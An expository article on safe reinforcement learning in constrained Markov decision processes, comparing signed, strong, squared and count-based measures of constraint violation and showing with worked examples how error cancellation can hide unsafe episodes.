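# Error Cancellation in Constraint Violation and Stronger Violation Measures for Safe Reinforcement Learning

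## Learning in an unknown environment under constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the behaviour has to respect. A typical case is a car learning to merge from an entrance ramp into dense highway traffic, which Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied in simulation in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*. A car that drives too aggressively merges fast but sometimes collides, while one that drives too cautiously reaches the end of the ramp before it merges. Many designers subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but the behaviour that maximises this weighted sum can still be unsafe. Li and colleagues therefore treat danger as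 a cost, separate from the reward, and limit its expected value. They adjust the limit to the user's risk tolerance and the density of the traffic.

### States, policies and the constrained problem

The underlying model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state (the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours), the learner picks an action (accelerate, brake, change lane), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step also brings a reward and a cost, which most of the theory scales to between 0 and 1. An episode is one complete run, such as one trip down the ramp, and the horizon H is its number of steps. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state at each step. Because two trips under the same policy can turn out differently, the theory uses averages. R(π)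 is the expected total reward of an episode under π, and C(π) is the expected total cost.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising R(π) over policies with C(π) ≤ α, where α is the threshold. There may be several costs, each with its own threshold. Some papers, including *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), write the constraint as a safety score that must stay above a threshold. Changing the sign converts one form into the other.

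The constraint limits the expected cost over trips, so a policy that satisfies it can still crash on a given trip, and a policy that violates it can finish without crashing. If the learner plays policy π_k in episode k, the episode gap is g_k = C(π_k) − α. The policy is unsafe if the gap is positive and overcautious if it is negative.

An example with one state, one step and two actions illustrates most of what follows. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and expected cost must be at most 0.5. Always taking the risky action violates the constraint, and always taking the safe one gives no reward. A policy that takes the risky action with probability p has expected reward p and expected cost p, so the best permitted policy takes each action with probability 0.5 and has expected reward 0.5.

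Without constraints, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and backward induction finds it by choosing the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the start. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) stresses that with constraints, there may be no optimal deterministic policy and backward induction can fail, since the right action in one state now depends on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) contains a two-state problem whose best policy is unique, usually random, and different for different starting distributions. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most as many states as there are constraints. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*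 (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) shows that with m constraints, it is also enough to choose randomly among m + 1 fixed plans once, before the episode begins.

### Learning while the episodes count

With a complete model of the environment, one can solve a CMDP as a linear program. In online learning, the learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and has no simulator to practise in. It plays K episodes, all of which count toward its performance. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) describes the protocol. Before each episode, the learner chooses a policy based on earlier data, then follows it until the episode ends. It sees only the states it passes through and the rewards and costs of the actions it took. This gives it one noisy sample of the policy's cost, but not g_k itself.

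The learner has to try actions to learn their costs, and trying them can violate the constraint. Suppose the threshold in the two-action example is lowered to 0.4 and the learner doesn't know which action is risky. Any first policy gives at least one action a probability of 0.5 or more. If that action is the risky one, the expected cost is at least 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.1, so no first policy is safe in both possible cases. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) likewise observes that in the initial rounds of a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and a single step, there is no information from which to select a safe strategy. Stradi and colleagues cite a stronger result by Bernasconi and co-authors (2022) that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both be safe in every episode with high probability and bring its average loss of reward down to zero, even in simple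 bandits.

Work in this setting usually also assumes that the designer already knows a strictly safe policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that a learner given such a policy can keep every episode within the threshold, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Stradi and colleagues consider this assumption mild because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. A parked car can do nothing without violating a constraint, but this is less clear for a car on the ramp, where Li and colleagues assign a cost to failing to merge before the road ends.

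A known safe policy helps because the constraint applies to expected cost. In the modified example, suppose the learner knows that one action has cost 0. It can then try the other with probability 0.4, and even if that action has cost 1, the expected cost is only 0.4. The larger the known policy's margin, the more often the learner can experiment. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) points out that a small margin may force the learner to repeat the known policy for many episodes, even if its reward is poor. Learning can be harder still if every action must be safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) describes cases in which knowing everything about the initial safe actions does not reveal whether any other action is safe. A learner that cannot risk an unsafe action must then keep to the initial ones, and it loses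 at least a fixed amount in every round.

### Regret and rates of growth

Regret is the reward that the learner gives up over all K episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the constraints. With R_opt for the expected reward of that policy,

Reg(K) = [R_opt − R(π_1)] + [R_opt − R(π_2)] + … + [R_opt − R(π_K)].

Individual regret terms can be negative, as Efroni and colleagues note, because an unsafe policy can earn more than any safe one. In the two-action example, always taking the risky action earns 1, while R_opt is 0.5, so the episode contributes −0.5 to the regret. A strong version of regret counts only the episodes that earn less than R_opt. The episode gaps also add up over the K episodes, either with their signs, so that overcautious episodes offset unsafe ones, or without this offsetting.

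A learner that never improves loses about the same amount each episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. Õ(√K) means at most √K times a constant and some power of log K, where the constant may depend on the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Sublinear rates differ greatly in practice, as the values below show. The values omit all constants and logarithms, and the average per episode is in brackets.

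| Rate | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √K | 100 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.001) |
| K^(5/6) | about 2,150 (0.22) | 100,000 (0.10) |
| K^(13/14) | about 5,180 (0.52) | about 372,800 (0.37) |

All of these rates appear in work on CMDPs. Efroni and colleagues prove √K bounds. For strong regret, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) obtain K^(5/6) in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, and Müller and colleagues obtain K^(13/14), or roughly K^0.93. At the K^(13/14) rate, a hundred times more episodes lower the average regret per episode only from 0.52 to 0.37.

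The constants matter too. Liu and colleagues restate the bounds of Efroni and colleagues as H²√(S³AK), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this exceeds HK, the most any learner could lose, until K reaches 400,000. The rates therefore indicate fairly well how methods scale, but they are poor predictors of the loss in a particular run.

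### A price on cost

Most practical methods do not solve the constrained problem directly. They attach a price to the cost and fold it into the reward. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − α),

that is, the expected reward minus λ times the gap. The number λ ≥ 0 is the dual variable, and it works as a price per unit of constraint cost. A policy above the threshold pays for the excess, and a policy below it receives a credit. With several constraints there is one price for each. Once the price is fixed, the constraint disappears, and what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward minus λ times cost at each step. Backward induction solves it, at a fraction of the computation that the linear program demands when there are many states.

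In the two-action example, the Lagrangian is p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ. The best response is to always take the risky action when λ < 1 and never take it when λ > 1. The correct multiplier is therefore λ = 1, but every policy scores 0.5 there, so it does not single out the coin flip. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) warns that solving the problem at a fixed multiplier is not generally equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Primal-dual methods therefore alternate between updating the policy and updating λ.

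Strong duality justifies the use of multipliers. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is at least R_opt, because the best permitted policy has a gap of zero or less and so incurs no penalty. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on R_opt, and strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals R_opt. In the example, the bound is the larger of 1 − λ/2 and λ/2, which is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for infinite-horizon problems with discounted rewards, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint strictly. The proof uses the fact that, for any weighted average of two policies' rewards and costs, there is a third policy that achieves it, so the best attainable reward is a concave function of the threshold. Strong duality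 can fail without randomisation. With deterministic policies only, the best permitted reward in the example is 0 while the lowest bound stays at 0.5, and Ono and colleagues show that this difference equals the reward gained by randomising.

The room to spare has a name and a size. The Slater gap ρ is the largest margin by which some policy satisfies every constraint at once, and in the two-action example it is 0.5. For a single constraint in a known environment it is easy to compute, as Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, observe: ignore the reward and minimise the cost. The gap also limits how high the correct price λ_opt can be. Let π_safe be the policy with the largest margin. At the correct price no policy scores above R_opt, and π_safe scores at least R(π_safe) + λ_opt ρ. Hence

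λ_opt ≤ (R_opt − R(π_safe)) / ρ ≤ H / ρ,

where the last step holds because an episode's reward lies between 0 and H. If the price were any higher, the credit for retreating to the safest policy would outweigh all the reward on offer. In the example the first bound gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is the correct price, and the cruder H/ρ gives 2. With several constraints the same argument bounds the sum of the prices. Algorithms use the result to confine λ to a finite interval, which Zuo and colleagues take to be four times as long as H/ρ. A gap of 0.01 in a one-step problem already pushes H/ρ to 100, and many regret bounds deteriorate with 1/ρ in the same way.

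### Optimism

A learner in an unknown environment has to decide what to explore as well as how to plan. The standard approach is optimism, which means planning with the most favourable model that is consistent with the data. The learner keeps average rewards, costs and transition frequencies for every state and action, along with a margin of error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. It then adds the margin to the rewards, subtracts it from the costs and plans as though the result were true. Efroni and colleagues require that the truly best policy stay among the permitted ones in every episode, and that no policy look worse than it is. If both conditions hold, the chosen policy looks at least as good as the best policy really is. Any shortfall in its actual performance must then come from errors in the estimates, which shrink for the states and actions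 the policy visits. An error of about 1/√k in each episode k adds up to at most 2√K over K episodes, which gives the √K rate.

Optimism about costs has a drawback. Suppose an action's average observed cost is 0.55, with a margin of error of 0.1. An optimistic learner uses an estimate of 0.45, which is below a threshold of 0.5, and may keep playing an unsafe policy until the data rule it out. Liu and colleagues' method, which assumes a known safe policy, is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about costs, so it uses an estimate of 0.65 for the same action. Their learner stays within the threshold throughout, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of H divided by the margin between the known policy's cost and the threshold.

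## Signed violation and how safe and unsafe episodes cancel

A learner that has to experiment will exceed the threshold in some episodes, and whoever judges it needs a way to add up the damage. The simplest total is the signed violation,

SV(K) = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K.

An unsafe episode raises the total and an overcautious one lowers it. With several constraints, each has its own sum of gaps, and the signed violation is the largest of these sums. Slack in one episode can therefore offset excess in another, but only on the same constraint, and this offsetting is called error cancellation. Signed regret is the regret Reg(K) defined earlier, whose terms also keep their signs.

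The name comes from Efroni and colleagues, who analysed four learning algorithms in 2020. Two of the algorithms solve a linear program before every episode, and for these they bounded the strong violation, max(0, g_1) + … + max(0, g_K). The other two use Lagrange multipliers for the constraints, and for these they could bound only the signed sum. They note that a strong bound implies a signed one, but not the reverse.

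No gap is larger than its positive part, so the signed violation can't exceed the strong violation, and any bound on the strong violation also bounds the signed one. The reverse fails because the signed violation is the total excess of the unsafe episodes minus the total slack of the overcautious ones. If the signed violation is at most 10, the total excess can still be as large as 10 plus the total slack, which can grow in proportion to K.

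### A learner that alternates

In the two-action example with threshold 0.5, suppose a learner takes the risky action in odd-numbered episodes and the safe action in even-numbered ones. The table compares its results over 1,000 episodes with those of a learner that plays the best permitted policy, the coin flip, in every episode.

| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Gap | Positive part of gap | Regret term |
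|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risky episode | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| One safe episode | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Alternating learner, total | 500 | 500 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Coin-flip learner, total | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alternating learner has signed violation 0 and signed regret 0, the same as the learner that makes no mistakes. But 500 of its episodes violate the constraint by the largest amount possible in this problem. Its strong violation is 250 and grows by an average of 0.25 per episode for as long as the learner runs.

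Regret can also cancel across episodes. Müller and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that a learner can have zero regret while it is unsafe every second episode, because its unsafe policies earn more reward than the best safe one. Unsafe episodes lower total regret and raise total signed violation, while safe episodes do the opposite. With the optimal multiplier λ_opt, no policy has a Lagrangian value above R_opt, so an unsafe policy's reward can exceed R_opt by at most λ_opt times its constraint violation. In the example, λ_opt is 1, and the always-risky policy reaches this limit.

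More than half of the episodes can be unsafe. If the threshold rises to 0.9, an always-risky episode has a gap of 0.1 and an always-safe one has a gap of −0.9. One safe episode then cancels nine risky ones, so a learner can be unsafe in 90% of episodes with a signed violation of zero. Its signed regret is also zero, because the best permitted policy earns 0.9 and the nine risky episodes each earn 0.1 more than that, which offsets the safe episode's shortfall. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) note in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a sublinear signed bound does not limit how many episodes violate the constraint by a given amount, whereas a strong bound does.

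The signed bounds that Efroni and colleagues prove hold at every episode, so a learner can't accumulate a huge violation and cancel it in the last few hundred episodes. In the original example with K = 1,000, suppose that, ignoring constants, signed violation and signed regret both stay below √1,000, or about 32, throughout. Because each action's reward equals its cost, signed regret here is exactly minus the signed violation, so the running total of the gaps must stay between −32 and 32. A run of always-risky episodes can then last for at most about 126 episodes. The bounds therefore limit long unsafe stretches, but they don't prevent alternation between safe and unsafe episodes, because the running total then never rises above 0.5.

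### What the signed sum gets right

Suppose that learning is only a means to an end, and what matters is the policy that comes out. One way to obtain such a policy is to pick one of the K policies played, each with probability 1/K, and follow it for a whole episode. The expected cost of this mixture policy is the average of the K expected costs, so its gap is

[C(π_1) + … + C(π_K)] / K − α = SV(K) / K.

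Dividing the signed violation and signed regret by K therefore gives exactly the mixture policy's violation and its shortfall in reward. If the signed violation is at most a constant times √K, the mixture exceeds the threshold by at most that constant divided by √K. The alternating learner's mixture takes the risky action with probability 0.5, which makes it optimal, although the learner never played an optimal policy.

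The policy must be drawn once for the whole episode. Suppose policy A reaches a certain state in 90% of episodes and acts safely there, while policy B reaches it in 10% of episodes and takes an action of cost 1. Drawing one of them with equal probability gives an expected cost of 0.05. Averaging their action probabilities at each step instead produces a policy that reaches the state half the time and takes the costly action on half of those visits, for an expected cost of 0.25. Drawing a policy for the whole episode averages how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, as the method of Zuo and Stradi illustrates. A single policy can reproduce the mixture by choosing actions in each state in proportion to these averaged frequencies. In the example, it takes the costly action on 10% of its visits to the state, so the expected cost is again 0.05.

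Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use a signed sum to measure constraint violation. They mainly aim to return a policy whose reward is within ε of the optimum and whose cost is at most ε above the threshold. They prove that Õ(SAH³/ε²) learning episodes suffice, which matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. If the returned policy must have no violation, the number rises to Õ(SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²)), where ρ is the Slater gap. These results are strong for the returned policy but less informative about accidents during training, which the paper's introduction also gives as a motivation.

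The signed sum is also the natural measure for a quantity that the learner can save in one episode and use in another. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to keep its average energy use below a limit. If all its trips draw on the same supply, a trip that uses little energy makes room for one that uses a lot. Efroni and colleagues describe a similar logic in conservative exploration, where a learner must perform at least about as well as a known baseline policy. The learner plays the baseline to build up a budget, then uses it to experiment.

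*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies a single run without episodes and makes a running total of excess cost part of the algorithm. The total z rises when a step costs more than the limit and falls when it costs less. Each step's reward then changes by Φ(z_old) − Φ(z_new), where Φ is zero for all negative totals, rises slowly just above zero and then climbs at a constant slope. A learner with a negative total can therefore exceed the limit without penalty until the total reaches zero. Once the total is well above zero, each further unit of excess cost lowers the reward by the same amount. This is the intended behaviour in one of the paper's examples, a wireless transmitter that has to keep its average delay within a bound.

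A defender of the signed sum can also point out that the constraint already allows some offsetting, because it limits an expected cost. Over 1,000 episodes, the coin-flip learner takes the risky action about 500 times, give or take 16, and the alternating learner takes it exactly 500 times. The total harm from their actions is about the same, yet the strong violation is 0 for the coin-flip learner and 250 for the alternating one. The learners differ in the expected cost of each episode before it begins. Under the coin flip, that cost is always 0.5, while under alternation it is 1 in odd-numbered episodes and 0 in even-numbered ones. If each episode is a ride with a different passenger, alternation puts all of the risk on half of the passengers, who are not compensated by the other half's safety. How the cost is divided among episodes hardly matters if it is charge drawn from a shared battery.

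### "Zero" and "bounded" violation

Some papers report a violation that stays at zero, or below a constant, however long the learner runs. Whether this protects individual episodes depends on the violation measure. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues contains one result that protects them and one that does not.

The first method starts from a strictly safe policy of known cost and, with high probability, keeps every episode within the threshold. The learner repeats this policy until a pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold. After that, it chooses only among policies whose pessimistic cost estimates satisfy the constraint. Here "zero violation" means that no episode is unsafe, so there are no unsafe episodes for safe ones to cancel.

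The second result does not require a known policy. The learner knows only that some policy achieves a certain cost below the threshold. The violation is now max(0, SV(K)), which is the signed sum, or zero if that sum is negative. Liu and colleagues prove that it stays below a constant independent of K. Because the maximum is taken after the summation, gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 give a violation of 0. Taking it for each gap before summing would give 0.5.

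The proof shows what the constant bound rests on. In episode k the learner aims for a tighter threshold α − ε_k, where the safety margin ε_k shrinks roughly as 1/√k. It estimates the cost of its policy as Ĉ_k and updates the price by

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + Ĉ_k − α + ε_k), starting from λ_1 = 0.

The new price is at least as large as the expression after the comma. Adding this inequality over all episodes shows that the sum of the estimated gaps Ĉ_k − α is at most λ_{K+1} − (ε_1 + … + ε_K). The estimates are not exact, so the true total also includes the estimation errors:

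SV(K) ≤ (sum of C(π_k) − Ĉ_k) + λ_{K+1} − (ε_1 + … + ε_K).

The first two terms both grow like √K, and so does the sum of the margins. Liu and colleagues choose margins large enough to cancel both terms. In units of H²√(S³AK) times a logarithmic factor, the estimation errors come to at most about 8 and the term from the final Lagrange multiplier to less than 2, while the margins add up to about 10. This leaves a constant from the early episodes, when the margin may be so large that no policy satisfies the tightened constraint.

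The accumulated margin thus offsets the accumulated error, but the inequality does not restrict which episodes the error occurs in. In the two-action example, suppose a learner aims for 0.4 instead of 0.5 and reaches it by taking the risky action in 400 of 1,000 episodes and the safe one in the other 600. Its signed violation is 200 − 300 = −100, which is clipped to zero, but it still has 400 unsafe episodes and a strong violation of 200. A shrinking margin protects individual episodes even less. Margins of 1/(2√k) add up to about 31 over 1,000 episodes, but the last one is only 0.016, far too small to offset a violation of 0.5.

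Zuo and colleagues object to the analyses of Liu and colleagues and of Kalagarla and colleagues because offsetting the total error with the total margin no longer works once cancellation is forbidden. The margin then has to cover the error in each episode. The objection applies to the second result of the 2021 paper but not to the first.

Kalagarla and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-PSRL, was published in 2025 in *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*. It keeps a probability distribution over possible transition models, draws one before each episode and plans as if it were true. The rest closely resembles Liu and colleagues' second method, with a shrinking margin and a known achievable cost but no known safe policy. The violation measure is even weaker, because it is the expected value of the signed sum, and the expectation also runs over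 the environments that the designer considered possible at the start. Slack in one environment can therefore cancel a large violation in another, even though the learner only ever faces one of them. Kalagarla and colleagues criticise earlier methods because they can cause many violations during learning, which is unacceptable in driving or power distribution, but their own bound does not rule this out either.

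A bounded violation can still be very large. The constant in the second result of the 2021 paper allows the largest possible violation in each of C″ initial episodes, where C″ is of the order H⁴S³A divided by the square of the known slack. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps and a slack of 1, that is 40 million episodes before constants and logarithms, so the bound is uninformative for any shorter run. The corresponding figure for Safe-PSRL is H³S²A, or 400,000 episodes.

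### Which measure the 2026 papers use

The problem was named in 2020, but signed sums remain common. Yu, Bae and Lee use them in two other papers from 2026, *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* and *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*. Both papers handle large state spaces by describing the environment with a limited number of known features, and allow the reward or loss to change arbitrarily between episodes. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, go further and have the learner discover the features itself. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, define both measures and give an algorithm for each.

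| Paper | Measure of violation | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, finite state spaces | Signed, clipped after summing | Main result concerns the returned policy |
| Yu and colleagues, linear mixture | Signed, clipped after summing | √K |
| Yu and colleagues, adversarial losses | Signed, clipped after summing | K^(3/4) |
| Liu and colleagues, low-rank | Signed, clipped after summing | K^(3/4) |
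| Yu and colleagues, average reward | Signed, not clipped, over the actual costs of T steps | √T |
| Yu and colleagues, first algorithm | Signed, not clipped | √K |
| Yu and colleagues, extended algorithm | Strong | √K |

Besides the sign of the gaps, the low-rank paper leaves out most of the learner's runs. In each of its K rounds, the learner runs the chosen policy once, and that run counts toward regret and violation. To collect data, it also makes two extra runs for each of the H steps, following the previous policy up to that step and then taking an action uniformly at random. These extra runs don't count, so with a horizon of 10, 20 of the 21 runs in each round are excluded. Liu, Xiong and colleagues state this openly and call the result a guarantee for deployment. But if the extra runs take place in the real environment, the guarantee doesn't cover most of the learner's behaviour,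 including all of its deliberately random actions.

Other work from 2026 avoids cancellation. Zuo and colleagues bound the strong violation, while Zuo and Stradi require every episode to satisfy the constraints. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) counts only positive terms in both the regret and violation curves for its quadrotor and building experiments.

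Readers cannot tell from the words "constraint violation" in an abstract which measure a paper uses, and comparisons between papers can obscure it too. In a 2021 comparison of earlier methods, Liu and colleagues listed the same √K violation for all four algorithms from Efroni and colleagues, although two of those bounds are strong and two are signed. Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison has a separate column for strong guarantees and lists the linear-mixture and adversarial-loss papers as lacking one. Their extended algorithm achieves the same √K growth under the strong measure as their first algorithm does under the signed one, even when the costs change arbitrarily between episodes, so in that setting, at least, ruling out cancellation does not worsen the rate in K.

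## Violation measures that count only the unsafe side

The strong violation, V⁺(K) = max(0, g_1) + … + max(0, g_K), is zero only if every episode is safe, and it never decreases as K grows. Many papers call it hard violation, but "hard" is ambiguous. Stradi and colleagues list three different requirements that are all called "hard constraints": V⁺(K) grows more slowly than K, V⁺(K) stays below a constant, and no episode is unsafe.

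A limit on V⁺(K) does not determine how the violation is spread over the episodes. A total of 10 can come from 20 episodes with a gap of 0.5 each or from 1,000 episodes with a gap of 0.01 each.

### The number of unsafe episodes

Let N_ε(K) be the number of unsafe episodes, out of the first K, with a gap greater than ε. If the strong violation V⁺(K) is at most B, then N_ε(K) is at most B/ε for every positive ε.

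To prove the bound, suppose n episodes have a gap of at least ε. Each adds at least ε to V⁺(K), and no other episode adds a negative amount, so nε ≤ V⁺(K) ≤ B. Dividing by ε gives n ≤ B/ε. This argument fails for the signed violation because the other episodes can add negative amounts.

For K = 1,000,000 and B = √K = 1,000, at most 10,000 episodes, or 1% of the run, can be unsafe by at least ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 the limit is 100,000 episodes, or 10%. At ε = 0.001 it is 1,000,000, the whole run, so the bound does not limit how many episodes can be unsafe by amounts this small.

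Slower rates make this limit on the number of unsafe episodes much weaker. Müller and colleagues correctly conclude from their K^(13/14) bound that the fraction of episodes unsafe by ε tends to zero. But for a million episodes, K^(13/14) is about 372,800, and dividing by ε = 0.1 gives a limit of 3.7 million, more than the number of episodes in the run. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for ε = 0.1 falls below K only after 10^14 episodes, when K^(1/14) exceeds 10.

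With a safety margin, the counting bound can limit the number of episodes with any violation at all. If the learner aims for α − ε instead of α, any episode that exceeds the true threshold exceeds the tightened one by more than ε, so the bound applied to the tightened threshold covers every unsafe episode. Müller and colleagues suggest a margin that equals K^(−1/4) for a √K bound. Over a million episodes, the margin is about 0.032 and at most about 31,600 episodes, or 3.2%, are unsafe. The margin also reduces reward. In the two-action example, a learner that takes the risky action with probability 0.468 instead of 0.5 earns 0.032 less reward per episode, or about 31,600 less over the run.

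A count also limits the sum. No gap can exceed the horizon H, so if at most N episodes have a gap above ε,

V⁺(K) ≤ N·H + K·ε.

Together, the two inequalities show that V⁺(K) grows more slowly than K exactly when, for every fixed ε, the fraction of episodes unsafe by more than ε tends to zero.

### The largest gap and the squared gaps

The largest single gap, G(K), is the largest of max(0, g_1), …, max(0, g_K). A bound on G(K) limits the violation in every episode, and it also bounds the strong violation, since V⁺(K) ≤ K·G(K). However, a largest gap of 0.01 still allows the strong violation to grow by 0.01 in every episode. Conversely, V⁺(K) ≤ B implies only that G(K) ≤ B, which is useless when B is 1,000 and H is 10.

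The sum of squared positive gaps,

Q(K) = max(0, g_1)² + … + max(0, g_K)²,

gives extra weight to large violations. A gap of 0.5 counts 2,500 times as much as a gap of 0.01, compared with 50 times in the plain sum. The measure comes from Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, who study a related problem without states. In each of T rounds the learner picks a point, then receives a convex loss function, and the point should satisfy fixed convex constraints. Their algorithm keeps both the regret and the squared sum within a constant times √T.

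A bound on the squared sum Q(K) is a weaker guarantee than a bound of the same order on the strong violation V⁺(K), because squaring shrinks every gap below 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives V⁺(K) ≤ √(K·Q(K)), so a squared sum of order √K implies a strong violation of order K^(3/4). Conversely, Q(K) ≤ H·V⁺(K), so a strong violation of order √K implies a squared sum of the same order. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) also notes that the plain positive sum is stricter when the constraint functions are bounded. For example, a learner that exceeds the threshold by 0.0316 in each of a million episodes has a squared sum of about 1,000 but a strong violation of 31,600.

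The limits on the number of unsafe episodes differ in the same way. At most Q(K)/ε² episodes can be unsafe by ε or more, which is 100,000 episodes when Q(K) = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. With a strong violation of 1,000 and the same ε, the limit is 10,000 episodes.

Yuan and Lamperski also bound the violation in every round by a constant times T^(−1/6), a factor that equals 0.1 for a million rounds. This bounds the largest gap, which few results do, but it requires conditions that a learner in an unknown environment cannot expect to meet. The violation in the first round must already be within this bound, and the learner must know the constraint functions. Their learner violates the constraints only because it skips a demanding computation, the projection of its point onto the permitted set. Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can make the largest gap shrink as K grows, because its first policy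 may already be unsafe by a fixed amount.

### Three learners compared

The table applies these measures to three learners in the two-action example with threshold 0.5. The first alternates between the risky and the safe action. The second takes the risky action with probability 0.51 in every episode. The third takes the risky action for 20 episodes and then takes it with probability 0.5. The last two rows compare the learners' rewards with those of the best permitted policy. The first of these rows uses signed differences, and the second counts only the episodes in which the learner falls short.

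| Over 1,000 episodes | Alternating | Constant 0.51 | Risky for 20, then 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed violation | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong violation | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe episodes | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Episodes unsafe by more than 0.1 | 500 | 0 | 20 |
| Largest gap | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squared positive gaps | 125 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Signed regret | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Strong regret | 250 | 0 | 0 |

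The alternating learner has the best signed violation and the worst strong violation. The other two tie on both, although one is unsafe in all 1,000 episodes and the other in only 20. The counting bound can't be improved using the strong violation alone, because both of these learners meet it exactly (10/0.01 = 1,000 and 10/0.5 = 20).

The tie depends on the length of the run. After 10,000 episodes, the constant learner has a strong violation of 100, while the third learner's is still 10. The growth of strong violation over episodes is therefore more informative than a single total.

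For a run of fixed length, the better measure depends on the harm. Zuo and colleagues justify strong measures with the examples of power grids, where violations add up to mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. The strong violation suits power grids if stress grows in proportion to the size of the breach. It suits anaesthesia less well because it can give the same score to 20 large breaches and 1,000 tiny ones. The size of the largest breach, or the number of large breaches, is more informative there.

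### Uniform-PAC bounds

Unsafe episodes can continue forever even when the strong violation grows slowly. A learner that always takes the risky action in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and flips the coin in all the others, has about √K unsafe episodes and a strong violation of about 0.5√K. It exceeds the threshold by 0.5 in each unsafe episode, and these episodes never stop. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves a general result of this kind for regret in problems without constraints. For any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, it constructs an algorithm that meets the bound in some environment and still makes infinitely many mistakes.

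An older kind of guarantee, the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, limits the number of mistakes directly. In an (ε, δ)-PAC bound, the designer fixes an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with an error above ε is then at most some polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem, however long the run. The constant 0.51 learner has no episode with a gap above 0.02, so none of its errors count at ε = 0.02, even though its strong violation grows forever. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms behave this way by design, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

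With probability at least 1 − δ, a uniform-PAC bound limits the number of mistakes for every ε > 0 at once, so no single ε has to be chosen. Dann and colleagues introduced the idea. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extended it to CMDPs by counting an episode as a mistake if its reward falls short by more than ε, and also if its gap exceeds ε.

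For every ε > 0, only finitely many episodes have a gap above ε, so after the last of them no gap exceeds ε. The positive part of the gap therefore converges to zero. The squares learner fails the test because it has infinitely many gaps of 0.5.

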